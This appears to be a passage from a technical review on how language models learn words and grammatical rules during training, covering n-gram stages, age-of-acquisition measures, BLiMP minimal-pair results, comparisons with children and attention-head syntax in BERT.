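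Decisions like this are also rare. If one word in a hundred depended on agreement with a distant subject, the formula could get the verb wrong every time and hardly affect the total. Few words in the test require factual knowledge either, because Michaelov and colleagues kept only sentences with no capital letters after the first word, which rules out most names of people and places.

A bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it, can even give an ungrammatical sentence a higher probability than a grammatical one. For *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small model on 100 million words and tested it on BLiMP, an English benchmark of 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs (two nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical). One set includes "Patrick is irritating to talk to" and the ungrammatical "Patrick is about to talk to".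 In a large corpus of American English, "is about" is 649 times as common as "is irritating", so a bigram model gives the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability.

In 24 of the 67 sets, the model on average favoured the ungrammatical sentences both early and late in training. Manna and colleagues suspect that misleading word pairs lead the model to favour the wrong sentences early on, and that later training fails to correct this. They considered 14 of these sets a fair test of the idea, and judged that word pairs favoured the wrong answer in 12 of the 14. This is weak evidence, because they made the judgements by inspection after sorting the sets by result, and had not yet built a bigram model to check them.

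In another 34 sets, the model favoured the right sentences from early on. Manna and colleagues inspected these sets in the same way and judged that short word sequences would favour the right answer in 30 of them. A model can therefore pass many grammar tests early without having learned the grammar they are meant to test.

At least one grammatical skill improves after the unigram stage. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) find in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* that Pythia-410M's predictions are closest to word frequencies at step 256. The model's accuracy on BLiMP's subject–verb agreement sets rises most steeply between steps 1,000 and 2,000.

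### Do the stages overlap?

In natural text, a model's predictions come closest to those of a unigram model first, then to those of n-gram models that use longer sequences, but the model starts to use longer sequences before it has finished with shorter ones. For example, the surprisal of Chang and colleagues' GPT-2 models was closest to that of a unigram model around step 1,000, but the models were already writing "of the first" repeatedly, which takes some knowledge of word order.

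An earlier study, *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), seems to show the same overlap. The predictions of its four models, including GPT-2 and BERT, kept moving closer to bigram probabilities after they had begun to move away from unigram ones. Earlier in training, the predictions approached both at once, but this is weaker evidence. Bigram probabilities partly reflect word frequency, so learning frequencies alone would produce most of the early movement toward bigram probabilities.

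*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) found a similarly gradual shift using more flexible rules. After "the tired dog", for example, a rule could ignore "tired" or let any word take its place. While a 160M-parameter model was training on children's stories, its predictions first approached rules that used up to four tokens of context and later moved away from them, while continuing to approach rules that used six or seven. After training, the best rule's top prediction matched the model's 79% of the time, and 68% of the time in a similar test on Wikipedia. But Nguyen picked the best rule for each prediction after seeing what the model predicted, so these figures describe the model's behaviour without explaining it.

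Models also keep what they learned in the earlier stages. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for small sets of weights that still make bigram predictions when all other weights, except those in a few basic components, are set to zero. In the finished Pythia-1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the vocabulary layers are enough to produce surprisals that correlate with bigram surprisals at 0.96. These subnetworks work best around step 4,000, over 2,000 steps after the whole model's predictions were closest to bigrams. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) finds that finished Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models also encode word frequency, along a single direction.

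Abrupt transitions do occur with artificial data. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) generated each training sequence from a different set of bigram probabilities, so the model had to work out the probabilities from the sequence itself. The model first gave all symbols equal probability, then used the frequencies of single symbols, and then switched rapidly to the frequencies of pairs.

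Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, saw the same staircase with 4-grams. The loss stayed for long periods at the level of each shorter n-gram and then dropped. They attribute these plateaus to the slope of the loss, which is almost zero in every direction when the model has fully learned a shorter n-gram, so training barely moves the weights. They prove this for a simplified two-layer transformer and very long sequences.

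The difference probably comes from what the model has to learn. In the artificial task, one method of counting pairs works for every sequence, so all predictions improve at once when the model learns it. In natural text, the model can learn common pairs such as "of the" long before rare ones, so the average over thousands of pairs changes gradually. That average may hide some sudden changes, since Chang and colleagues found that the loss on individual tokens often rises or falls abruptly.

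## When is each word learned, and what decides the timing?

Psychologists use a checklist, the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory (CDI), to estimate when children learn their early words. Parents mark the words their child says, and a word's age of acquisition is the age at which half of all children say it. For a language model, researchers can count training steps instead of months. But even before training, a model gives every word in its vocabulary some probability, so researchers have to decide how much probability counts as knowing a word.

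### The halfway point

In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen developed a method that later studies have built on. They took 611 words from the CDI and found up to 512 occurrences of each in text that their models had not been trained on. At each of 208 checkpoints, they averaged the word's surprisal over those occurrences. They measured surprisal in bits, so a probability of one half is 1 bit and each further halving adds another. They then fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the averages and found the step at which the curve passed halfway between chance and the word's lowest average surprisal. They defined the word's age of acquisition as the logarithm of that step.

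Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words. Guessing at random gives each word a surprisal of log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. If the model's best average for "kitty" is 4 bits, the cutoff is

(15.6 + 4) / 2 = 9.8 bits.

If the fitted curve crosses 9.8 bits at step 2,000, that is when the model acquired "kitty".

This cutoff is easy to reach, since a surprisal of 9.8 bits corresponds to a probability of only about 1 in 900, compared with 1 in 16 at the model's best. A model can reach it for common words without using context. If a word makes up one in every 500 words of text, a model that has learned only word frequencies gives it a surprisal of 9 bits everywhere, below the cutoff. For words like "for" and "the", the age of acquisition may therefore show only when the model learned that they are common. For very rare words, surprisal can rise at first. "Lollipop" is so rare that a model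 predicting from frequency alone gives it a surprisal above chance, and Chang and Bergen saw its curve shift in that direction early in training.

Using chance as the starting point avoids the absurd results that a simpler choice, the midpoint of the fitted sigmoid, can give. For the word "for" in one model, the top of the fitted curve was at 156,753 bits, and its midpoint fell less than a billionth of a step into training. The choice of 50% matters less. When Chang and Bergen tried other cutoffs in increments of 10%, nearly all the effects they had found kept the same direction.

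### Frequency decides most of the timing

Chang and Bergen trained two transformers (GPT-2 and BERT), an LSTM and a BiLSTM on books and Wikipedia. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads text in order and keeps a running summary, and a BiLSTM reads in both directions. The researchers then tested whether five properties of words that help predict when children learn them also predict when the models do, and ran the same analysis on data from children.

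| Property | Language models | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Common words earlier in all four | Common words earlier |
| Length of the sentences a word appears in | Words in long sentences later, except in the LSTM | Words in long sentences later |
| Number of letters | Long words earlier in all four | Long words later |
| Concreteness | No clear effect | Concrete words earlier |
| Lexical class | Verbs and adjectives before nouns and function words in the LSTM and GPT-2; no clear effect in the other two | Nouns before verbs and adjectives; function words last |
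| Variance explained by frequency alone | 91% to 94% | 1% |
| Variance explained by all five | 92% to 95% | 43% |

The first four rows show the effect of each property with the others held constant, so frequency can matter for children even though it explains only 1% of the variance by itself. Function words such as "if" are very common, but children say them late, which hides the fact that children say common words earlier within each word class.

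The models' first words included "the", "and" and "she", and their last included "kitty", "popsicle" and "quack". Children start with words like "mommy", "ball" and "woof", and say "which" and "would" late. Some of this contrast arises because words like "kitty" are more common in parents' speech than in Wikipedia. The comparison in the table is fairer because Chang and Bergen took the children's word frequencies from transcripts of speech to children.

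Chang and Bergen found no effect of concreteness in language models. They take this as evidence that children learn concrete words early because they can see and touch what the words refer to, not because those words appear in more predictable sentences. This is plausible, though books and Wikipedia are poor evidence of how predictable a word is in speech to a toddler. To explain the effect of word length, they suggest that models take longer to learn short words because these tend to have more meanings, but they did not test this.

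The finished model's surprisal can't fully replace checkpoints as a guide to when the model learned each word. Surprisal and learning time are closely correlated (0.88 to 0.92), but mostly because both depend on word frequency. Controlling for frequency lowers the correlation to between 0.22 and 0.46.

### Does surprisal measure knowledge of a word?

A model that gave "dog" a high probability everywhere would do very well on this test for "dog", because the test covers only places where the word belongs. *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models* (Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt, 2025) therefore compares nine measures. Each combines one set of places (where the word occurs, where it doesn't, or both) with one of three quantities: surprisal in real text, surprisal weighted by how probable each context is under the model itself, or the gap between the model's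 log-probabilities and those of a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B.

Some of these measures rise and fall during training, so a halfway point would mean little. Ficarra and colleagues instead dated each word by when its measure settled, or stayed close to its neighbouring values. This date marks when the model stopped changing its predictions for the word, whether or not they were good.

Ficarra and colleagues studied when GPT-2 models trained on about 600 million words learned each word. When they measured learning by a word's surprisal in places where it belongs, frequency alone explained 61% of the variance in timing. It explained only 6% when they used places where the word doesn't belong, so the strong effect of frequency depends partly on the measure. However, all five word properties together explained only 8% of the variance in the second case, so that measure could be capturing a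 subtler kind of knowledge or could be mostly noise.

None of the nine measures put the words in an order much like the one in which children learn them. The correlations with children's ages of acquisition never exceeded 0.31 in either direction. Training on speech to children did not help. However, that collection was by far the smallest of the three Ficarra and colleagues used, which may have cancelled out any benefit.

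Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2025), in *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, object that predicting a word in a sentence is different from knowing that the word exists. They borrowed a task from psychology in which people see a real word and an invented one, such as "sending" and "monding", and pick the real one. A model passes if it gives the real word lower surprisal when each word follows only a space. On common words, Pythia-14M was right 67% of the time and Pythia-1B 88%. When the words appeared in a suitable sentence, the scores rose to 91% and 98%. A model with fewer than 500,000 parameters that reads text one character at a time scored 98% without the sentence context.

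Models that read characters learned to recognize words first and improved on grammar later, as children do. In models that read words and pieces of words, including Pythia, both skills improved together. Bunzeck and Zarrieß conclude that these models depend on context to recognize words.

However, the scoring may put models that read word pieces at a disadvantage, because it averages surprisal over the tokens in a word. For example, "sending" might be a single token with a surprisal of 13 bits, while "monding" splits into "mond" at 16 bits and "ing" at 2. The average for "monding" is 9 bits, so the invented word gets the better score, even though its total of 18 bits makes it less probable. Models that read characters don't have this problem, because both words have the same number of letters. The averaging might also explain why a GPT-2 model that reads word pieces scored 36% on common words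 and 79% on rare ones, since common words are more likely to be single tokens. The gap between the two kinds of model may be real, but comparing total surprisal would be a better test of it.

A word's internal representation can also keep changing after predictions have settled. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* compares the probabilities of right and wrong word forms, such as "I love books." and "I love book." In Pythia, the probability of the right form starts to climb by about 100 million tokens, or around step 50, and levels off between 1 and 10 billion. The similarity between the model's internal word vectors and their final values starts to rise quickly only after 1 billion tokens, and levels off after 100 billion. The paper concludes that models learn the forms of words before their meanings. But this similarity only measures how far a representation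 still has to move, so it can't show when the representation became good enough to use. The falling learning rate would also slow the movement late in training anyway.

### Scoring models against children

The BabyLM challenge is a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, closer to the amount of language a person hears while growing up. Its organizers have tried two ways of comparing word learning in models and children.

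The first BabyLM Challenge included an optional task of predicting the age at which children learn each word. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) lists average errors between 2.04 and 2.07 months for all participating models. That range is about one day, so the task barely distinguished the models. No entry beat the ordinary small model used as the baseline.

The organizers of the third BabyLM challenge adopted Chang and Bergen's method, as Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. Entrants had to submit checkpoints every million words up to 10 million, every 10 million up to 100 million, and every 100 million up to a billion, counting repeated text. The score is the correlation between the model's ages of acquisition and children's. The organizers revealed this task only two weeks before the deadline, to stop entrants from tailoring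 their models to it. It is now a regular part of the evaluation, listed among the official 2026 tasks in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026).

A high score would not necessarily mean that a model learns as children do. Entrants may choose their own training text, and frequency largely determines when a model learns a word. A team could therefore raise its score by choosing text in which "ball" and "kitty" are common and "which" is rare.

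### Are single words learned abruptly?

The steepness of a word's learning curve is a separate question from its timing. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, measured it for GPT-2 models trained on 24 million words of conversation with children, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. For each word, let s be the share of the total improvement in surprisal that the model has made so far. The fitted sigmoid then means that

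s / (1 − s) = (D / D₅₀)^κ,

where D is the amount of training text so far, D₅₀ is the amount at which the model is halfway, and κ is the steepness. A sudden jump would give a very large κ, but Frank's estimates cluster around 1. At that value, going from 10% to 90% of the improvement takes 81 times as much training, because s/(1 − s) has to rise from 1/9 to 9. By this measure, models learn words very gradually.

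For children, Frank replaces s with the probability that a child says the word and D with the child's age. Estimates of κ for five groups of children speaking English, Norwegian or Japanese range from 10.6 to 13.3. At these values, a child with a 10% chance of saying a word at 20 months would have a 90% chance by about 28 to 30 months. Frank argues that children get better at learning from what they hear, so they need fewer examples of words they learn later, while models show no such acceleration.

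The models had been trained on the same 24 million words up to 20 times, which might have slowed their later progress. Frank therefore trained 180 separate models on collections of different sizes, from half a million words upwards, and again found no acceleration. Fitting the same kind of curve to both sets of data did not remove the difference either. But saying a word is a yes-or-no event, while a model's surprisal is averaged over about 50 passages, which can hide jumps just as averaging over test questions can.

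Suppose "kitty", again with chance at 15.6 bits and a best value of 4 bits, appears in four test passages. The model learns to predict it in each passage in a single step, at steps 1,000, 4,000, 16,000 and 64,000. The average surprisal falls from 15.6 bits to 12.7, 9.8, 6.9 and finally 4. A line through these points slopes down steadily when training steps are plotted on a logarithmic axis. The age of acquisition is step 4,000, when the model still can't predict the word in half of the passages.

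Chang and colleagues studied five GPT-2 runs, following a million tokens, each in one particular passage, instead of averaging across passages. They fitted a curve that could both rise and fall. Frequency was still the main influence on timing. It explained 76% of the variance, and adding five other properties raised this only to 78%.

The sudden rises and falls in individual tokens' curves tended to occur at similar points in all five runs. In a typical case, a token's curve in one run was closer to its own curve in another run than to the curves of 99.93% of other tokens. The runs had different initial weights and saw the training text in different orders, so the contents of a single batch can't explain a jump the runs share. Chang and colleagues infer that the model has to reach a certain state first, perhaps by learning something else that the prediction depends on. They have not identified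 what that is for any specific jump.

Models also forget words in particular passages. Among tokens that the models eventually predicted very well, 269 had gone through some of the largest increases in surprisal during training. In 92% of these cases, surprisal suddenly rose by more than 2.5 bits, which cuts the word's probability to less than a fifth, and later recovered. Forgetting was less common for words that were likely given the previous four tokens. A rise in surprisal need not make the model worse overall. After "a cup of", a model may shift probability from "tea" to "coffee" and so do worse on a passage that continues with "tea", while matching English better in general.

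Following single passages creates a new problem, because the halfway rule assigns a learning date even to words the model never learns to predict. Chang and colleagues looked at 122 tokens that were among the earliest acquired but very unlikely given the four tokens before them. For 96% of them, the model never improved on chance by more than 5%. Most had their lowest surprisal in the first 1,000 steps, while the model was still learning word frequencies, after which their surprisal rose.

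Abrupt changes in single passages probably account for only part of a word's gradual learning curve. When a model learns that a word is common, the word's surprisal falls in every passage at around the same time, so averaging across passages hides little of that early change. Later improvements depend more on the particular passage, so the average can hide many abrupt changes.

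## In what order are grammatical rules learned?

A word's surprisal depends heavily on how common the word is. Tests of grammar reduce this influence by comparing two sentences that share nearly all their words, called a minimal pair. Most studies of when models learn grammar use BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) generated the pairs from templates that linguists wrote, so that each set tests one contrast.

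### Scoring a pair

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. With invented figures, a model might score one pair like this:

| Word | "The cats annoy Tim" | "The cats annoys Tim" |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| cats | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| annoy / annoys | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| Tim | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Whole sentence | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

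The model gets the pair right because it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The size of the difference doesn't matter. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs the model gets right, and chance is 50%. On a set of 1,000 pairs, random guessing would nearly always score between 47% and 53%, so a score of 40% means the model consistently favours the wrong sentence.

Words after the verb also affect the sentence's probability. If "Tim" had a probability of 0.01 after "annoys", the ungrammatical sentence would get the higher probability, even though the model gave "annoy" a higher probability than "annoys" after "cats". Warstadt and colleagues found that scoring only up to the critical word gives similar averages, but one of their models, Transformer-XL, did much better on agreement with this method.

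BLiMP groups its sets into 12 phenomena. Here are eight of them, with the accuracy of a finished GPT-2 Large and of individual people:

| Phenomenon | Example, with the wrong form in brackets | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner–noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chair (chairs). | 93% | 92% |
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust (disgusts) Kayla. | 89% | 91% |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broke (broken) the unicycle. | 84% | 97% |
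| Filler–gap dependencies | Brett knew what (that) many waiters find. | 81% | 87% |
| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped him (himself). | 80% | 87% |
| Negative polarity items | The truck has clearly (ever) tipped over. | 79% | 88% |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than (at most) six guys. | 71% | 87% |
| Island effects | Which bikes is John fixing? (Which is John fixing bikes?) | 71% | 85% |

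In a filler–gap dependency, a word such as "what" comes at the front of a clause and leaves a gap where a noun would normally go, as after "find" in "What did she find?" Islands are parts of a sentence that such a word can't move out of. Negative polarity items are words like "ever" that normally need a negative or a similar word nearby. Binding rules determine what words like "himself" can refer to.

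### From agreement to islands

Models learn agreement early and the rules for gaps and islands later. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) compared versions of RoBERTa trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and about 30 billion words. RoBERTa, like BERT, fills in hidden words. Nearly all the improvement on agreement came between 1 million and 10 million words. For filler–gap dependencies and islands, 90% of the improvement was spread between 1 million and 100 million words. None of the models learned the quantifier rules well.

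Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why models learn agreement before questions and relative clauses. The words that have to agree are usually close together, while questions and relative clauses often link distant words. Agreement is also more common, with several examples in most sentences. Since agreement has both advantages, the comparison can't show which matters more.

These models were trained separately and each was tested at the end of its training, so their word counts don't carry over to checkpoints of a single run. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) reports that Pythia-1B is still at about 50% on subject–verb agreement after 128 million tokens. By then it had been trained on over ten times as much text as the RoBERTa models that had already made most of their gains on agreement. But it had taken only 64 steps, with the learning rate still near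 zero, whereas a model trained to completion on 10 million words can go over them many times.

Pythia-1B scores above 90% on subject-verb agreement by 4 billion tokens, or step 2,000. Its learning curve also has a smaller bend at 1 billion tokens, which may mean that it learns some kinds of agreement before others. It seems to learn agreement for subjects with irregular plurals first, then for sentences in which another noun separates the subject and verb, such as "The sisters who met Cheryl bake."

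Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) followed a single RoBERTa run through about 62 checkpoints in *Probing Across Time*. They first trained small classifiers to read grammatical labels, such as parts of speech, from the model's internal activations. On average, 97% of the improvement on these tests came in the first 20% of training. The model learned irregular forms and both kinds of agreement in the table at least as fast, but took longer to learn some other BLiMP phenomena. On most tests of facts and common sense, it needed over half of the run to reach 97% of its best score. Because this threshold is relative to the model's own best score, a rule the model never learns can appear to be learned early.

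The gap between early and late rules also appears in LSTMs, which Warstadt and colleagues trained on increasing amounts of text, up to 83 million tokens. Each doubling of the training text raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points on reflexive pronouns ("themselves" or "herself"), 4 on determiner–noun agreement, and less than half a point on islands. They estimated that, at this rate, the models would need well over 10²⁰ tokens to match people on islands. GPT-2 Large, trained on roughly 8 billion tokens, scored 71% on islands, compared with 47% for a fully trained LSTM. The two models differ in design as well as data, but progress on a late rule can evidently speed up.

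The order may be partly specific to English. In *BLiMP-RO*, Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on 10 million words of Romanian video captions. The models scored 65% to 68% on agreement, about 76% on word order and 82% on the choice of verb mood. These results don't contradict the English ones, because Romanian marks agreement on many more words and the tests cover different contrasts. But they suggest that agreement comes early in English partly because English marks it on so few words.

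### Do separate runs follow the same order?

Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, trained four copies of a four-layer GPT-2 from different seeds, a 12-layer GPT-2, and two sizes of Transformer-XL. At each checkpoint, they measured the model's accuracy on all 67 BLiMP sets and calculated how closely these 67 scores correlated between models.

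The four seeds already had highly correlated lists by step 10,000, when they still predicted text poorly. The two sizes of GPT-2 learned at different speeds, so Choshen and colleagues compared them at points where they predicted text equally well, and found correlations above 0.9. The models even tended to get the same individual pairs right, with an agreement score (kappa) of 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Changing the training text to subtitles, news or web pages made more difference than changing the seed, but the difference shrank during training.

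Two models' scores can correlate even if the models don't learn rules in the same order. A unigram model, which uses only word frequencies, gets 7 of the 67 sets completely right and 8 completely wrong, so any two models that have learned word frequencies will have similar scores before either has learned a rule. Choshen and colleagues found stronger evidence of a shared order by comparing one checkpoint of the larger GPT-2 with the smaller model throughout training. The correlation peaked when the two had about the same average accuracy, then fell as the smaller model's accuracy rose further, as expected if both learn the rules in the same order. However, the smaller model's average never rose above 67%, so the comparison does not cover the hardest rules.

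Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, measured the order more directly. They trained 48 GPT-2 models from different seeds on Wikipedia articles and gave them 96 tests from BLiMP and two other collections every 100 steps. For the 64 tests on which the models ended up above chance, they recorded when accuracy reached 90% of its final value. The resulting orders had an average correlation of 0.74 between runs. The models did not finish one rule before starting another, since accuracy on 95% of the tests was already rising within the first 300 steps. The late rules were mostly slow ones. (Some of this early progress may reflect word frequencies.)

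Evanson and colleagues also compared the models with 54 Hebrew-speaking children, who produce simple sentences first, then questions, then relative clauses. In 46 of the 48 models, subject–verb agreement passed 55% accuracy in these three constructions in the children's order. This is weaker evidence than 46 independent matches would be, because the models shared an architecture and a training text and so were likely to learn the constructions in the same order as each other, whatever that order was. A single order of three constructions has a one-in-six chance of matching the children's.

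The models hadn't really learned the third construction either. In a phrase like "the cat of the lady", both nouns are singular, so a model can choose the right verb by matching it to the nearest noun. In relative clauses, the models never scored above chance when the nearest noun differed in number from the subject, but this doesn't show in the average over sentences where the nouns match and sentences where they differ.

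### Why scores fall below chance

A model that simply lacked a rule would score about 50%. Scores can fall near 0% because the wrong sentences in a set often have something in common, such as a more frequent word. Evanson and colleagues found that their models favoured plural verbs early in training. Accuracy therefore rose sharply and later dropped on sentences that needed a plural verb, while it fell and then rose on ones that needed a singular verb.

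A simplified example shows how the rise from 0% can look abrupt. Suppose that the wrong word in every pair is ten times as common as the right one, and that the rest of the sentence adds nothing to either score. A model that knows only word frequencies gives the right word 1/11, or 9%, of the two words' combined probability, and gets every pair wrong. As it learns the rule, the context begins to favour the right word:

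| How strongly context favours the right word | Right word's share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1/11 = 9% | 0% |
| 4 to 1 | 4/14 = 29% | 0% |
| 8 to 1 | 8/18 = 44% | 0% |
| 12 to 1 | 12/22 = 55% | 100% |

In real sets, the words differ in frequency, so accuracy takes longer to rise. Choshen and colleagues saw this kind of recovery in three sets where the unigram model scores 0%. Their small GPT-2 also started at 0% and then improved.

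However, the models also did well from the start on four other sets that the unigram model fails, so they were not simply counting words. Choshen and colleagues built a version of GPT-2 that ignores word order. Early in training, the ordinary model's pattern of scores was closer to this version's than to those of n-gram models, but later the n-gram models became the better match. So the models at first chose between sentences mostly by which words came before, and only later by how those words were arranged.

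A bias can also produce a high score without knowledge of the rule. Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, trained a 124M GPT-2 on 100 million tokens of web text, repeated 20 times. The model scored 24% on sentences where "what" is right because a distant gap follows, and 98% on matching sentences where "that" is right because there is no gap. A model that always chose "that" would score 0% on the first set and 100% on the second. Researchers who looked only at the second set would conclude that the model had learned the rule.

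Some scores stay low or fall after rising. One set of test sentences contrasts pairs like "It's herself that Anna blamed" and "It's herself that blamed Anna." Renduchintala and Bhatia's GPT-2 scored 37% on this set. When they trained the same design on 10 billion tokens, accuracy rose and then fell, ending at 36%. Even Llama 3 70B, trained on over 15 trillion tokens, scores only 50%.

To test whether such constructions are too rare in ordinary text to be learned, they replaced a little of the 100-million-token collection with generated passages that included the construction. About 30 examples raised accuracy on the "herself" set from 37% to 72%, and about 3,000 raised it to 79%. With 3,000 examples, scores improved on eight of the nine sets where the original model did worst. Rarity is therefore a good explanation for the "herself" set. It is a less certain explanation for the sets with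 small gains, because scores can change a good deal for other reasons. Adding generated text that did not target any construction lowered one set's score by 11 points.

Choshen and colleagues describe test sets on which accuracy starts high and then falls. They point out that models can solve some of these sets using word pairs, for example by preferring "not ever" to "probably ever", and suggest that models lose this advantage as they stop behaving like n-gram models. But Renduchintala and Bhatia's GPT-2 finished with 99% on the set with the "ever" example, so learning the rule does not always involve this decline.

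### Abrupt, gradual or irregular?

The same phenomenon can change category with the measure, so the table gives both:

| Phenomenon | Curve | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B | Abrupt on a linear axis, gradual on a logarithmic one | Percentage of pairs right at each checkpoint |
| Agreement and irregular forms in small GPT-2 models | Gradual | Percentage of pairs right at each checkpoint |
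| Word forms such as "books" and "book" in Pythia | Gradual on a logarithmic axis | Probability of each form |
| Filler–gap dependencies and islands in RoBERTa | Gradual on a logarithmic axis | Percentage of pairs right in separately trained models |
| "It's herself that Anna blamed" in GPT-2 | Irregular: up, then down | Percentage of pairs right during training on 10 billion tokens |
| Singular verbs in GPT-2 | Irregular: down, then up | Percentage of pairs right every 100 steps |
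| Quantifiers in RoBERTa | Never learned well | Percentage of pairs right in separately trained models |

Agreement in Pythia-1B is the best candidate for an abrupt change in these studies. Accuracy rises from chance to over 90% within the first 1.4% of the run, but the step number doubles five times during that rise. The steepest part may also fall in the gap between the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 2,000, as it does in Pythia-410M.

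Probabilities suggest a more gradual change. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* includes the full stop in its word-form tests, so that "I love book" can't continue as "I love book clubs". In both Pythia-70M and Pythia-12B, the probability of the right form rises over at least a tenfold increase in training text. OLMo-3 levels off later than Pythia, between 10 billion and 100 billion tokens, though it has no checkpoints early enough to show when the rise began. By the end, both families make the right form 30 to 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

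The case for a sudden change is stronger in BERT, where Chen and colleagues found a sharp rise on BLiMP that remained when they used a continuous score. For models that predict the next word, Bunzeck and Zarrieß concluded in *Fifty Shapes of BLiMP* (2024) that no single curve fits all of grammar, and they described some curves as "unruly".

### What changes after accuracy levels off

A model can judge a sentence's form correctly without understanding what the form means. *CxMP* (Oba and Sugawara, 2026) tested whether models understand the meanings of nine sentence patterns, or constructions. After a sentence like "Anna covered Beth with a coat", a model should give "The one who provided the coat is Anna" a higher probability than the same sentence ending in "Beth".

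In OLMo-2 7B and 13B, average accuracy on BLiMP reached about 80% by 50 billion tokens and then gained only one or two points. Accuracy on the CxMP pairs began rising at around 10 billion tokens and continued until the end of training. Part of this delay may come from the format, since the model has to connect two sentences and understand a phrase like "the one who provided".

Oba and Sugawara also swapped the names and switched between asking who provided the coat and who received it. A model that always picks the first name would get one version right and the other wrong. The difference in accuracy between the versions was small at first, grew, and then shrank late in training. Oba and Sugawara interpret this as the model first answering at random, then using shortcuts, and then better understanding the meaning.

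A model's internal workings also keep changing while its accuracy stands still. Bayazit and colleagues studied this with a crosscoder, a small network that describes the activations of several checkpoints with one shared list of features. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the activations in the model's middle layer when three checkpoints read the same text. The crosscoder calculates

f = ReLU(W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + W₃x₃ + b),

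where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and then reconstructs the activations of each checkpoint c from f:

x̂_c = V_c f + d_c.

Training adjusts the matrices W and V and the constants b and d to make the reconstructions accurate while keeping most of the 16,384 numbers in f, called features, at or near zero. Because the checkpoints share one list of features, researchers can follow the same feature from one checkpoint to the next.

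For each checkpoint, Bayazit and colleagues then estimated how much the model's preference for the right verb would change if they set a feature to zero. They divided the size of this effect by the total for all three checkpoints. A feature with effects of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 would get scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so it matters most at the second checkpoint.

In Pythia-1B, the important features at 1 billion tokens often responded to specific pieces of words, such as "-ans" in "vans". By 4 billion tokens, they included a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, which scored 0.02 at 1 billion tokens, 0.68 at 4 billion and 0.30 at the end of training. A feature for prepositions scored 0.99 at the end, although accuracy on agreement had barely changed since 4 billion tokens. The multilingual BLOOM-1B used more shared features for agreement in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese at 341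 billion tokens than at 55 billion, although its accuracy was similar at both points. Hindi shared few features with the other languages, and most of the shared ones responded to punctuation or brackets.

The researchers labelled the features by hand from the texts that activated them most, so the labels are open to interpretation. They estimated the features' effects from gradients instead of removing each feature in turn. Each comparison included only three checkpoints, so they can't tell whether the more general features replaced the ones for word pieces suddenly or gradually.

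## Does attention to syntax appear suddenly, and does grammar depend on it?

Shortly before the BERT models improved so sharply at grammar, some of their attention heads began to specialize in particular grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this specialization syntactic attention structure (SAS). To test whether the models needed SAS to learn grammar, they trained more models with a penalty that discouraged it.

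### From attention to a parse

In the sentence "The hungry dog chased a cat", "hungry" describes "dog", and "dog" is the subject of "chased". Linguists record such links as dependency relations, in which every word except the main verb has one parent. The parent of "hungry" is "dog", and the parent of "dog" is "chased".

When a BERT attention head processes a word, it gives every word in the passage a weight, and these weights add up to 1. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated the word with the largest weight as the head's guess at a related word. They tested all 144 heads of a finished BERT model on newspaper text with known parses, and compared each head with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, such as the next word:

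| Relation | Example (word → parent) | Best head | Best fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | "a" → "cat" | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object | "cat" → "chased" | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Subject | "dog" → "chased" | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun modifying a noun | "bread" → "knife" | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All relations | | 34.5% | 26.3% |

No single head is a good parser, as Htut, Phang and Bordia (2019) also found in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, but some heads are very good at one relation. It is important to compare heads with a fixed-distance rule because, for nouns that modify nouns, the best head does no better than always guessing the next word. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), a study of translation models, therefore counts a head as syntactic only if its accuracy is at least 10% higher than such a rule's.

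Chen and colleagues combine the specialists into one parse. Let α_ij be the weight that a head gives to word j when it processes word i. The head's guess at the parent of word i is

the word j with the largest value of max(α_ij, α_ji).

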